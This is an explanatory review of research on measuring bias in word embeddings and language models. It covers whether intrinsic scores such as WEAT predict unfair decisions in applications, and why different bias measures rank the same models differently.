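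The theorem concerns protection against every possible classifier, including absurd or malicious ones. An employer who wanted good nurses would use the nursing classifier, which makes no errors and so satisfies equalized odds automatically. Lechner and colleagues themselves distinguish malicious users from those who only want accuracy. The theorem also assumes perfect accuracy on both tasks, so it doesn't rule out partial successes like the seven tasks out of ten that Madras and colleagues reported. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives a more positive result for unknown tasks, with approximate guarantees for seven group criteria at once. The guarantees are exact only when the criteria don't conflict.

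Vendors can also add their own data. Lechner and colleagues show that two features that are each perfectly fair alone can be completely unfair when used together. For example, give everyone a random number, 0 or 1. Then give them a second number that equals the first for members of group A and differs from it for members of group B. Neither number alone reveals anything about a person's group, but anyone who has both can tell which group each person is in by checking whether they match. A bank that combines a cleaned vector with its own customer records may therefore recover the group information the designer removed, and testing the vector alone could not have ruled this out.

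## Do embedding scores predict unfair decisions?

Researchers who removed bias from embeddings in the late 2010s mostly assumed that this would make the systems built on them fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT. They tested the assumption and found no reliable relationship between embedding scores and unfair behaviour. Later studies have reported correlations from below zero to above 0.9, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they compared.

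### Making embeddings more and less biased

A correlation study needs many embeddings with different amounts of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues produced them as follows:

1. They trained vectors on Wikipedia or on tweets, using skip-gram or fastText, a related method that builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside the word.
2. They changed the amount of bias. One method removed sentences before training. Dropping stereotypical sentences, such as those that pair "she" with "housekeeper", lowers the bias, and dropping sentences that go against the stereotype raises it. The other method worked on finished vectors and pushed stereotypical pairs of words apart or pulled them together.
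3. They computed the WEAT effect size.
4. They trained a system on the vectors, which stayed fixed during this training, and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another.

They avoided methods that only delete a gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that such methods leave a word's neighbours almost unchanged, so the methods could lower a WEAT score without changing much that an application relies on.

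The first application was coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from the WinoBias dataset. One is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and a matching sentence replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. A system that relies on stereotypes does better with "he", and the gap between its results on the two kinds of sentence measures its bias. The second application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared tweets aimed at men with tweets aimed at women, and in Spanish they also examined tweets aimed at migrants.

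They compared groups on recall and precision. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, so a gap in recall is a gap in false negative rates. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are right. In the earlier screening example, the precision figures were 80% and 50%, the shares of shortlisted applicants who were suitable.

The relationship was clearest for coreference with skip-gram vectors, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall. With fastText vectors, there was no significant correlation. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive among embeddings altered after training and moderately negative among those altered before it, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, neither gender nor migrant bias showed a positive correlation overall.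 The Spanish data were more limited, partly because the researchers had to write new word lists because almost all the nouns for both science and art in the existing translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine.

The unaltered embeddings gave another reason for doubt. Hate-speech detectors built on fastText vectors were 10 points more precise for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women, while those built on skip-gram vectors were 4 points less precise. Both kinds of vector came from English tweets, so the training method alone seems able to change which group gets the worse service.

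Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly and use WEAT only for studying bias in texts. They expected that more complicated models would not improve the correlation.

### Matching the word lists

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the embedding tests and behaviour tests being compared often concerned different stereotypes. A WEAT test on mathematics and the arts measures associations with school subjects, whereas WinoBias is about jobs. A low correlation between them could mean that embedding scores don't predict behaviour, or only that one stereotype doesn't predict another.

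They therefore took their word lists from the applications' own data. For coreference, they used the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words that were statistically typical of hateful tweets and of each group, and added a comparison between white-sounding and African-American-sounding tweets. They generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines the two.

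| Application | Matched lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matched lists, WEAT predicted coreference bias very well, and RNSB, a classifier-based measure, had correlations of 0.56 to 0.67. The standard lists showed no relationship, even for the skip-gram vectors, where Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a moderate one.

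Katô and Miyao changed the word lists for altering the embeddings as well as the lists for measuring them, so the difference between the two conditions may not come from the measurement alone. In the matched condition, they moved the WinoBias jobs toward or away from "he" and "she", measured the position of those same words, and then tested the system on sentences containing them. In the standard condition, they moved words for things like mathematics and family. The jobs may hardly have moved in that condition, which would have left little variation in coreference bias for any score to predict.

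The experiment therefore shows that WEAT tracks coreference bias when someone deliberately moves the relevant words. But a developer choosing between embeddings that two companies trained in the ordinary way may be comparing much smaller differences, and those differences won't be confined to one set of words.

Unfairness in hate speech detection remained hard to predict, though it may be weakly related to embedding scores. If a detector associates African-American-sounding words with hate, it should flag more tweets containing them, including harmless ones, which should lower its precision on those tweets and raise its recall. Katô and Miyao worked out the expected direction for gender in the same way and were disappointed by the size of the correlations. But all eight of their correlations between matched WEAT scores and the gaps in precision and recall have the predicted sign. Only one,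 at 0.33, is statistically significant by itself, and the eight aren't independent.

The F1 gap barely changes for the same reason, since opposite changes in precision and recall largely cancel when combined. Katô and Miyao also suggest that hate-speech detection is fundamentally different from what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a detector has to use the whole tweet. WinoBias is closer to WEAT because it mostly tests whether a system links a job to a pronoun.

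Even for coreference, a system could have a good WEAT score and still be unfair. When WEAT was zero, the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was still about 0.1. This remaining gap may come from the coreference system's training text or from associations that WEAT misses. The study doesn't separate the two. Katô and Miyao warn developers not to replace the coreference test with WEAT, because doing so would underestimate the bias.

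### Language models that learn from new examples

The coreference and hate-speech systems left the word vectors fixed. Fine-tuning a language model changes its vectors and trains it on new labelled examples, so a score measured before fine-tuning can miss more.

In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 existing models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For each measure, they computed a score for every group and then the variance of those scores, which is zero for a model that treats all groups alike. The correlations of CEAT (the version of WEAT for words in context) with four application measures ranged from −0.42 to 0.67.

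Mismatched word lists were again part of the problem. The CEAT lists contained pleasant and unpleasant words, but three of the application measures concerned toxic language. When Cao and colleagues used lists of toxic and non-toxic words instead, eight of the nine relevant correlations rose and the ninth stayed the same. The largest increase, from 0.21 to 0.91, was for gender bias in the toxicity of text the models wrote. Most of the correlations were still too weak to be statistically significant. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for the writing test, and with 12 models a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to meet the usual significance threshold.

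Comparing variances also doesn't show which group is worse off. If one model favours Christians over Muslims and another favours Muslims over Christians by the same amount, they get the same score. A high correlation would then mean that the two measures give similar results for how unequal a model is, but not necessarily for which group it disadvantages.

Application measures can also be unstable. Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, from 0.5 to 1.0. On five sample prompts, the share of sentences that a classifier rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. They kept the temperature fixed in their main comparison, but an embedding score computed before anyone has chosen a temperature can't reflect its effect.

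Correlations across existing models don't show what would happen if a developer removed the bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this on two classification tasks in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards, and biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the remaining disparities. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*.

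For example, if the hospital fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions that favoured women for nursing jobs, the model can learn that preference even if "nurse" was neutral to begin with. But the starting model still mattered in Steed and colleagues' experiments, where simply changing how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data didn't work if the model had been pre-trained.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad and colleagues reduced bias during fine-tuning and then checked what had changed inside the model. Their measure, called compression, uses a probe to estimate how easily gender can be read from the model's vectors. The easier this is, the less extra information someone who has the vectors needs to record everyone's gender.

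Katô and Miyao report that compression correlated fairly well with application bias. A probe likely has an advantage because it can use any pattern in the vectors, including the closeness of "nurse" to "receptionist", and doesn't depend on a few chosen words. But Orgad and colleagues tested only gender, and a probe can also find information that an application never uses.

More recent evidence suggests that reducing a model's stereotypes can make its decisions a little fairer. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They measured the gap between the probabilities a model gave the two answers, then trained the model to narrow it. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the gap fell from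 0.560 to 0.059.

They reduced the stereotypes in three models and used each model to predict credit risk, employment and income. They made each prediction in two ways, by training a simple classifier on the model's vectors and by fine-tuning the model itself. For each combination, they computed three gaps between men and women: in accuracy, in the rate of positive predictions, and in error rates. Of the 54 gaps, 47 were smaller after the stereotypes were reduced.

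Most of the improvements were modest. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to predict income, the difference in positive predictions fell only from 0.308 to 0.303, although the stereotype score had fallen by almost 90%. On the small German credit dataset, the gap in error rates rose from 0.130 to 0.240. The significance tests for the fine-tuned models compare only nine results for each kind of gap, and these results share models and datasets. Arzaghi and colleagues say their results don't establish a direct or steadily increasing relationship between stereotype scores and fairness. Their findings are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues if a model's initial stereotypes have some effect but the training labels have a larger one.

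### When the vectors make the decision

Some software ranks CVs by cosine similarity without training another model on top, an arrangement that Wilson and Caliskan studied in 2024. If x is a CV and j is a job advert, the CV's ranking score is cos(x, j). Men's average advantage for that job is

mean of cos(x, j) over men's CVs − mean of cos(x, j) over women's CVs

This is the same calculation as WEAT's association score, with the advert in place of the target word and the CVs in place of the attribute words. Here the embedding score already measures the application's output, so nobody needs a correlation study to connect the two.

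The effect on applicants still depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose that equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply, that men's CVs score 0.01 higher on average, and that the employer shortlists the top 10%. If the scores in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 14% of the men and 6% of the women are shortlisted. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figures are 10.4% and 9.6%. The same difference in cosine matters far more when the applicants' scores are close together. This is a good reason to divide the difference by the spread, as WEAT's effect size does, as long as the spread comes from real CVs.

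A standard WEAT test on "nurse", "he" and "she" is less directly connected to the ranking. A CV's vector also reflects the person's schools, hobbies and previous jobs, some of which may differ by gender. The association with pronouns could be small while the CVs are far apart, or the reverse.

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied search, where the vectors also determine the result. They used models that place images and text in a shared space. For each photograph of a face, they calculated an association score, which measures how much closer the photograph lies to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest of about 20,000 short texts, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged people's pleasantness ratings of the words. Finally, they correlated the association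 scores with these averages across the photographs in each group.

They also ran text-to-image searches and measured which groups appeared in the results. Across 114 analyses, covering three models and six groups defined by race and gender, the average correlation was 0.83. This is much stronger than most results for fine-tuned models, and they attribute the difference to the lack of further training.

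Part of the correlation follows from the method, because both numbers come from cosines between the same photograph and similar words. A face that lies closer to "happy" than to "abusive" will tend to retrieve happier words. The researchers reply that the result isn't trivial, since the correlation varies between groups and is weaker for underrepresented ones. That is fair, but the experiment is still closer to checking that retrieval uses the embeddings than to testing whether bias scores predict a separate decision. The main correlations also compare photographs within a group, so they don't directly show differences in how the model treats different groups.

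In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 image-text models and reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 with accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. The "performance" in the title is this accuracy, which doesn't measure whether a model treats groups fairly, so the paper isn't further evidence that embedding scores predict unfair decisions.

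The strongest correlations were for tests that don't involve people (0.56 for flowers and insects, and 0.78 for musical instruments and weapons). Unsurprisingly, models that recognised pictures more accurately also tended to place flowers nearer to pleasant things. Two of the gender correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), so in those tests more accurate models tended to associate women less strongly with pleasantness, relative to men. None of these correlations shows whether more biased embeddings lead to more unfair decisions.

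There is some evidence of a causal link in language models too. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) is a case study of an LSTM, an older type of language model. Altering gender bias in the model's input embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the model, changed the bias in its later behaviour. However, an embedding score on its own may not predict the size of this effect.

### Models that answer prompts

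Many organisations now give a language model written instructions and use its answer without retraining the model. No simple cosine similarity determines that answer. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that stereotypes persisted when models were used this way, in four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families.

In one study, researchers gave each model WinoBias sentences and compared the probabilities of the two jobs the pronoun could refer to, then asked about the same sentences as multiple-choice questions. For each job, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Within each model, the results from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 jobs. On a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

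This is good evidence that a prompt doesn't automatically remove stereotypes. But the researchers used the same bias measure on the same task before and after prompting, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. They consider this a strength, because different measures may disagree for reasons unrelated to the model. However, it doesn't test the harder question of whether an embedding score predicts hiring decisions.

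A high correlation within a model is also a poor guide to the size of its bias. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, while the jobs stayed in nearly the same order. The correlation doesn't show which of two models will be more biased, either. Falcon was less biased than the smaller Llama model before prompting (29.5% against 36.9%) but slightly more biased afterwards (28.2% against 27.8%).

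The wording of the prompt can matter more than the original association. Sivakumar and colleagues added statements to the prompt that contradicted stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. In the smaller Llama model, the correlation with the original biases changed to −0.62, so jobs that had leaned male now tended to lean female. In Falcon, the correlation was 0.87 with the same method. A score computed without the prompt couldn't have predicted either result.

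Models prompted to screen CVs also don't always follow familiar stereotypes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often thirteen models accepted male and female applicants. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, and two models showed no clear difference. The researchers suggest that later training to make models behave well may have shifted their decisions in favour of women. The study didn't measure associations, so it can't show how well they predict decisions. But if a model associates men with careers and favours women when it screens CVs, its association score would wrongly suggest that it favours men.

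Some researchers think associations should also be measured through prompts. In one such test, the model has to choose whether a word such as "career" goes with "Julia" or "Ben". Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, cite Bai and colleagues' finding that these tests predict bias better than embedding measures do. They also point out that outsiders can't access the vectors inside many large models, so prompting may be the only option. But doing better than embedding measures is a low standard, and prompted associations can also fail to predict decisions.

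### The Chilean surname study

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested prompted associations with Chilean surnames: ten linked to the country's elite, ten common and ten rare. The study included the rare names to check that the models were responding to status and not just to unusual spellings. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts.

In the test of associations, each model had to divide 100 points between possible levels of university prestige, or types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. In the test of decisions, each model had to score 192 invented profiles of people seeking a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. The same profile appeared with different surnames, so differences in its scores could not come from the person's qualifications.

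The table compares elite with common surnames. The first column of figures shows how many more points the models gave to high-status backgrounds. The second shows the difference in decision scores, in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring elite surnames.

| Model | Status association (points) | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.000 |
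| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, which still gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than rare ones. The effects on decisions were tiny. In five models, the results ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations, a limit set in advance. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule this out, and Llama 4 Maverick was close to the limit. Llama 4 Maverick had the only individually significant effect in favour of elite surnames, although its association was among the weakest.

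Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With only eight models, the estimate is very imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The estimate also depends on the units. Abdullah X used raw score points, but the standardized effects in the table give a correlation of about −0.19. The more detailed analysis, with 80 combinations of models and surname pairs, gave a correlation of 0.065.

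The results for individual models are more informative than the correlation. Gemini linked elite surnames very strongly with high status but gave the profiles practically the same scores whatever the surname. So a strong association isn't enough to produce unequal treatment. The study can't show how association and treatment would be related when treatment differs substantially, because treatment barely varied here.

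The decision task may have made it easy for the models to ignore surnames. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and most prompts stated how to weigh them. An employer who asks a model which applicant "seems right" leaves more room for irrelevant impressions to affect the choice. However, the study's prompts without explicit weights showed no significant advantage for elite surnames after correction for multiple tests. The study omitted planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had exceeded its budget limit by about 35 cents.

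The study also measured answers to prompts, not embeddings. A model's answer to a question about surnames depends on its vectors, but also on the wording of the question and on training about when to make such guesses. When the prompts allowed the models to say that a surname was not enough information, four of them did so every time, even though three of the four had shown a significant association when forced to answer. The results are therefore evidence against using prompted associations to predict decisions, but only indirect evidence about WEAT.

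### Conditions for a useful prediction

An embedding score predicts unfair decisions best when the application compares the same vectors in the same way. If a hospital ranks CVs by their cosine similarity to a job advert, measuring those similarities for men and women amounts to testing the ranking. Each further stage can weaken the link between score and decision. A classifier learns from labels, which may themselves be biased, and a prompted model's output also depends on its instructions. Such a stage can bias decisions even when the representation is neutral, or stop a biased representation from affecting them.

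The test items also need to match the decision. A hospital should use its own adverts and realistic CVs, and examine the same groups and the same kind of unfairness in both measurements. Matching helped in the studies of word embeddings and language models, but the hate-speech results show that it may not be enough when the system responds to the whole context.

What the hospital wants to predict also matters. The highest correlations come from comparing jobs or photographs within one model, or from comparing embeddings that researchers deliberately altered. They support claims such as "this model's bias is worse for carpenters than for cashiers" or "moving these words will change this system". Someone choosing between independently trained models needs a correlation across such models, for which the evidence is much weaker. Cao and colleagues found a few strong correlations among many weak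 ones, and the surname study has too few models to be conclusive.

Finally, the score has to be calibrated against real outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't establish that a score of zero means equal treatment, as the remaining gap in coreference showed. The hospital could run both measurements on several versions of its system to see how changes in the score relate to changes in the shortlist. It could then check small updates to the same system with the embedding score alone, which takes less work. It would need to test the decisions again after changing the model, the training labels or the prompt.

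## Does the choice of measure change which systems are judged biased?

Different measures of bias often rank the same models differently, and a model can come second by one measure and last by another. A hospital trying to choose the less biased of two models may therefore get a different answer depending on the measure it uses. This happens with both word vectors from the 2010s and current language models. The rankings differ partly because the measures define bias differently, and partly because of the scales they use and ordinary measurement error.

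### Seven embeddings, four measures

In 2020, Badilla and colleagues compared seven pretrained word embeddings using four bias scores. Two were WEAT's test statistic and effect size. The others were Relative Norm Distance (RND), which compares straight-line distances, and Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which trains a classifier. One of the embeddings was a version of Google's word2vec with the gender direction removed by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

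WEAT compares two groups on two lists of attribute words, while RND uses only one attribute list. The researchers therefore wrote 25 queries, seven on gender and nine each on ethnicity and religion, each with two group lists and two attribute lists. They ran WEAT on each whole query and RND on one attribute list at a time. For each measure, they averaged the absolute values of each embedding's scores and ranked the embeddings from least to most biased, so they never had to compare a WEAT score with an RND score.

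Each cell below gives an embedding's rank by WEAT, WEAT's effect size, RND and RNSB, in that order. Rank 1 is the least biased.

| Embedding | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 2 |
| fastText | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 5, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 3, 1 |
| GloVe (Twitter) | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 6, 5 |
| GloVe (Wikipedia) | 4, 7, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 6, 4 | 7, 7, 5, 3 |
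| Lexvec | 6, 5, 7, 7 | 2, 2, 7, 7 | 3, 6, 7, 6 |
| word2vec, gender removed | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 4, 3, 1, 3 | 6, 5, 1, 4 |
| word2vec | 7, 6, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4, 6 | 5, 4, 4, 7 |

The rankings largely agree for gender. For ethnicity, Lexvec is the second least biased embedding by both WEAT scores but the most biased by RND and RNSB. For religion, the word2vec vectors without gender come sixth by WEAT and first by RND. The rank correlations between each WEAT score and each of the other two measures, calculated from these ranks, range from 0.43 to 0.75 for gender, from 0.14 to 0.36 for ethnicity and from −0.25 to 0.32 for religion.

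The agreement on gender is weaker than it looks because one of the seven embeddings had been edited to have little gender bias. Without that embedding, the correlation between WEAT and RND falls from 0.61 to 0.37. With only seven embeddings, a rank correlation must also reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and most of these correlations don't.

Combining the topics can hide disagreement between the measures. Over all 25 queries, ConceptNet, fastText and the edited word2vec vectors rank in the top three by every measure. The edited vectors come first by WEAT only because their gender score is so low, which doesn't help someone concerned about religious bias.

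### What could produce the reversals

Badilla and colleagues report the disagreements without tracing them to the formulas. The explanations below are inferences from the formulas and the published scores.

RND depends on vector length, so doubling the length of every vector doubles RND but leaves all the cosines unchanged. RND ranks the seven embeddings in the same order for gender and ethnicity, and for religion only the two GloVe embeddings change places. Such similar rankings would be surprising for three kinds of prejudice, but a property of the whole embedding, such as vector length, would explain them.

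The two word2vec embeddings support this explanation. Removing gender should barely affect associations with ethnicity, and the two WEAT scores for ethnicity barely change (0.53 to 0.52, and 0.19 both times). But RND falls from 0.15 to 0.03. For religion, the WEAT scores are again almost the same, while RND falls from 0.20 to 0.03. Bolukbasi's method rescales the vectors it edits to length 1, and most of the original vectors are longer, so the edited embedding's first place for religion may have little to do with religion.

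RND also counts differences that WEAT cancels out. Suppose one group's surnames are closer than another's to both pleasant and unpleasant words by the same amount, perhaps because they are more common in the training text. RND shows bias on both lists, but WEAT shows roughly none because it subtracts one difference from the other. Lexvec's results for ethnicity fit this pattern. Its WEAT score is 0.47, just above the lowest (0.46), but its RND score is 0.73, almost three times the next highest.

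RNSB has a different peculiarity in that it treats every name separately. Suppose each of two groups has two surnames, and in both groups the classifier gives one surname a 0.9 probability of being negative and the other 0.1. The groups fare equally, and the WEAT score for the same pattern would be zero. But RNSB is about 0.37, higher than any average in the study, because the four names differ from one another.

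Some ranks are also nearly tied. On ethnicity, five embeddings have WEAT scores between 0.46 and 0.53, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so Lexvec's second place is uncertain. Its last place by RND is much clearer.

The labels on the two WEAT columns may also be swapped. Dividing the test statistic by the effect size should equal the number of words in a target list times the standard deviation of their scores. For ConceptNet on religion, this is 0.96 / 0.11, or about 9. Standard deviations of these scores are usually well below 0.1, so the lists would need more than 90 words. If the labels are swapped, the ratio is 0.11, which is plausible for a short list. The main reversals would remain, since both columns rank Lexvec second for ethnicity and put the edited word2vec vectors fifth or sixth for religion.

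### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot study

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, became interested in embeddings because firms use them in customer-service chatbots and document search. In January 2025 it published research by its staff, though not as guidance to firms. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, examined six embeddings for bias by gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background. They restricted all six to the same 58,264 words and used four techniques:

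- Analogies: the program completed 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to …", and the researchers judged which answers were biased and which made no sense.
- WEAT: they tested ten stereotypes chosen in advance, such as an association of age with responsibility.
- Direct Bias: they measured how far each word in the vocabulary leaned along a direction for each characteristic.
- A classifier: like Gonen and Goldberg, they removed those directions and checked whether a program could still tell which way a word had leaned.

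| Embedding | Biased analogies | Nonsensical analogies | Significant WEAT results, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 3 |
| word2vec | 19 | 22 | 4 |
| spaCy | 24 | 26 | 1 |
| SBERT | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| BERT | 16 | 53 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 88 | 1 |

The most biased embedding is spaCy when measured by the analogies, but word2vec when measured by WEAT. On Direct Bias, BERT had by far the largest average scores for gender, age and disability, while GPT-2 had the largest for ethnicity.

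Some of these results reflect the technique more than the embedding. GPT-2 produced few biased analogies, but 88 of its 95 answers made no sense. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that it failed to capture associations between single words, including prejudiced ones. A low bias score is reassuring only if the embedding also represents ordinary meanings well, as SBERT did.

GPT-2's Direct Bias scores are also hard to interpret. The directions for gender, ethnicity, region, class and disability had much the same words at their extremes, including "quartered" at one end and words like "excavator" at the other. The words overlap so much, and have so little to do with the five characteristics, that the directions probably don't measure any of them.

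The techniques also gave conflicting results on whether removing the directions had reduced bias. Direct Bias fell almost to zero in most cases, as designed, and most of the significant WEAT associations shrank. But the number of biased analogies rose in all six embeddings, from 4 to 29 in SBERT, for example. After the procedure, spaCy completed ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor with "unemployed". The classifier could still identify which way a word had originally leaned at least 77% of the time for every embedding and characteristic.

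Dwyer and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough because each uses its own definition of bias. They recommend using several techniques and judging the results in the context where a firm will use the embedding. WEAT detects only the stereotypes someone thought to test, and its result depends on the word lists. Direct Bias covers the whole vocabulary, but only along one direction. In every embedding except GPT-2, that direction explained no more than 40% of the variation between the word pairs that defined it.

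Their WEAT results probably understate the stereotypes. They report no significant association of men with work and women with family, which surprised them because Caliskan and colleagues had found a strong one in the same word2vec vectors. They suspect the difference comes from using words such as "he" and "she" instead of first names. The order of the word lists is another likely cause. They put women before men and work before family, so the stereotype gives a negative score, but the significance test detects only positive ones. For word2vec, the effect size is −0.57 with a p-value of 0.996, which would be about 0.004 if the test were run in the other direction.

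The same thing seems to have happened with disability and ill health, where the effect sizes are strongly negative in all six embeddings and the p-values are above 0.99. That association comes partly from the word lists, because "unhealthy", "unfit" and "unwell" are on both the disability and ill-health lists. Counting these reversed results would raise word2vec's total from four to seven and BERT's from one to three, so word2vec would still look worse than BERT by WEAT and better by Direct Bias.

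### Language models

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found similar disagreements in language models. They first used a single model, BERT, and drew 20 random sets of stereotypically male and female jobs. Two good measures should agree on which sets show more bias. They scored the sets with SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, placing the jobs in different supposedly neutral sentences. The results for "There is the …" and "The … is there" were almost unrelated, even though the two sentences use the same words.

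Results from different sentences agreed much better when the researchers used the vector of the inserted word instead of the vector of the special marker at the start of the sentence. The random sets of jobs therefore did differ enough for measures to agree, and using the marker's vector had obscured those differences.

Delobelle and colleagues compared several measures across five models. Some embedding measures correlated strongly with the models' bias in predicting people's professions from their biographies, and others only weakly. Five models are too few to establish which measure is best. The researchers advise against measures that compare embeddings directly, partly because the results also vary with the choice of vector. They recommend testing the finished application as well.

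Different measures often use different stereotypes, so it can be hard to tell why they disagree. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, removed this difference by using the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in two tests. The token probability test compares how likely a model finds a stereotype about an LGBTQ+ person with how likely it finds the same stereotype about, say, a straight person. The entailment test measures whether the model treats one sentence as following from another, for example whether "They are transgender" implies "They are overly sensitive". The right answer is that the first sentence neither implies the second nor rules it out. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model leans toward the stereotype, so 50 means no lean overall.

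They tested nine models, each in its original form and in two versions with further training to reduce bias, one on news articles and one on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community. These are some of the results for the versions trained on tweets:

| Model | Token probability, before → after | Entailment, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | 74.5 → 41.1 | 62.5 → 51.4 |
| BERT Large Uncased | 64.1 → 43.2 | 69.4 → 65.5 |
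| BERT Large Cased | 70.7 → 56.9 | 63.2 → 70.7 |
| RoBERTa Base | 69.2 → 54.3 | 73.5 → 77.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8 → 38.7 | 59.9 → 72.4 |

The token probability score fell in all 18 retrained versions, while the entailment score fell in ten and rose in eight. The largest rise was in BERT Large Cased after training on news, when its entailment score went from 63.2 to 79.5 and its token probability score fell from 70.7 to 58.5. The two measures also ranked the nine original models differently. BERT Large Uncased was the second least biased by token probability and the seventh least biased by entailment.

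Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of turning the entailment probabilities into a score, and none had an R² above 0.328 with token probability. They conclude that the two tests don't seem to measure the same behaviour. That may be right, but the eight entailment scores were also weakly related to each other, and only five of the 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5. They also trained each model for the entailment task only once, so some of the differences between models may come from that training run. Noise in the entailment scores could explain their low R² with token probability even if both tests measure the same behaviour.

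The wording of a test can matter as much as its type. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six language models which pronoun they associated with physical attributes such as baldness or long hair. Some prompts mentioned gender or gave an explicit instruction, and others did neither. On average, changing the prompt moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender and giving instructions made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. When the researchers made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published benchmarks, the bias scores changed and sometimes reversed.

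Mentioning gender moved about 60% of the probability in most models but had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The result of comparing Llama with another model could therefore depend on the prompt. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned to respond differently to text that resembles a bias test, but they stress that ordinary statistical learning could explain this without the models being aware of a test.

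The result also depends on whether a measure uses the model's probabilities or only its most likely choice. If the probability of "he" drops from 0.51 to 0.49 and "she" gains the difference, a score based on probabilities hardly changes, but one that records only the more likely pronoun switches from "he" to "she". Gao and Kreiss found larger and more variable shifts when they counted a model's choices than when they used its probabilities.

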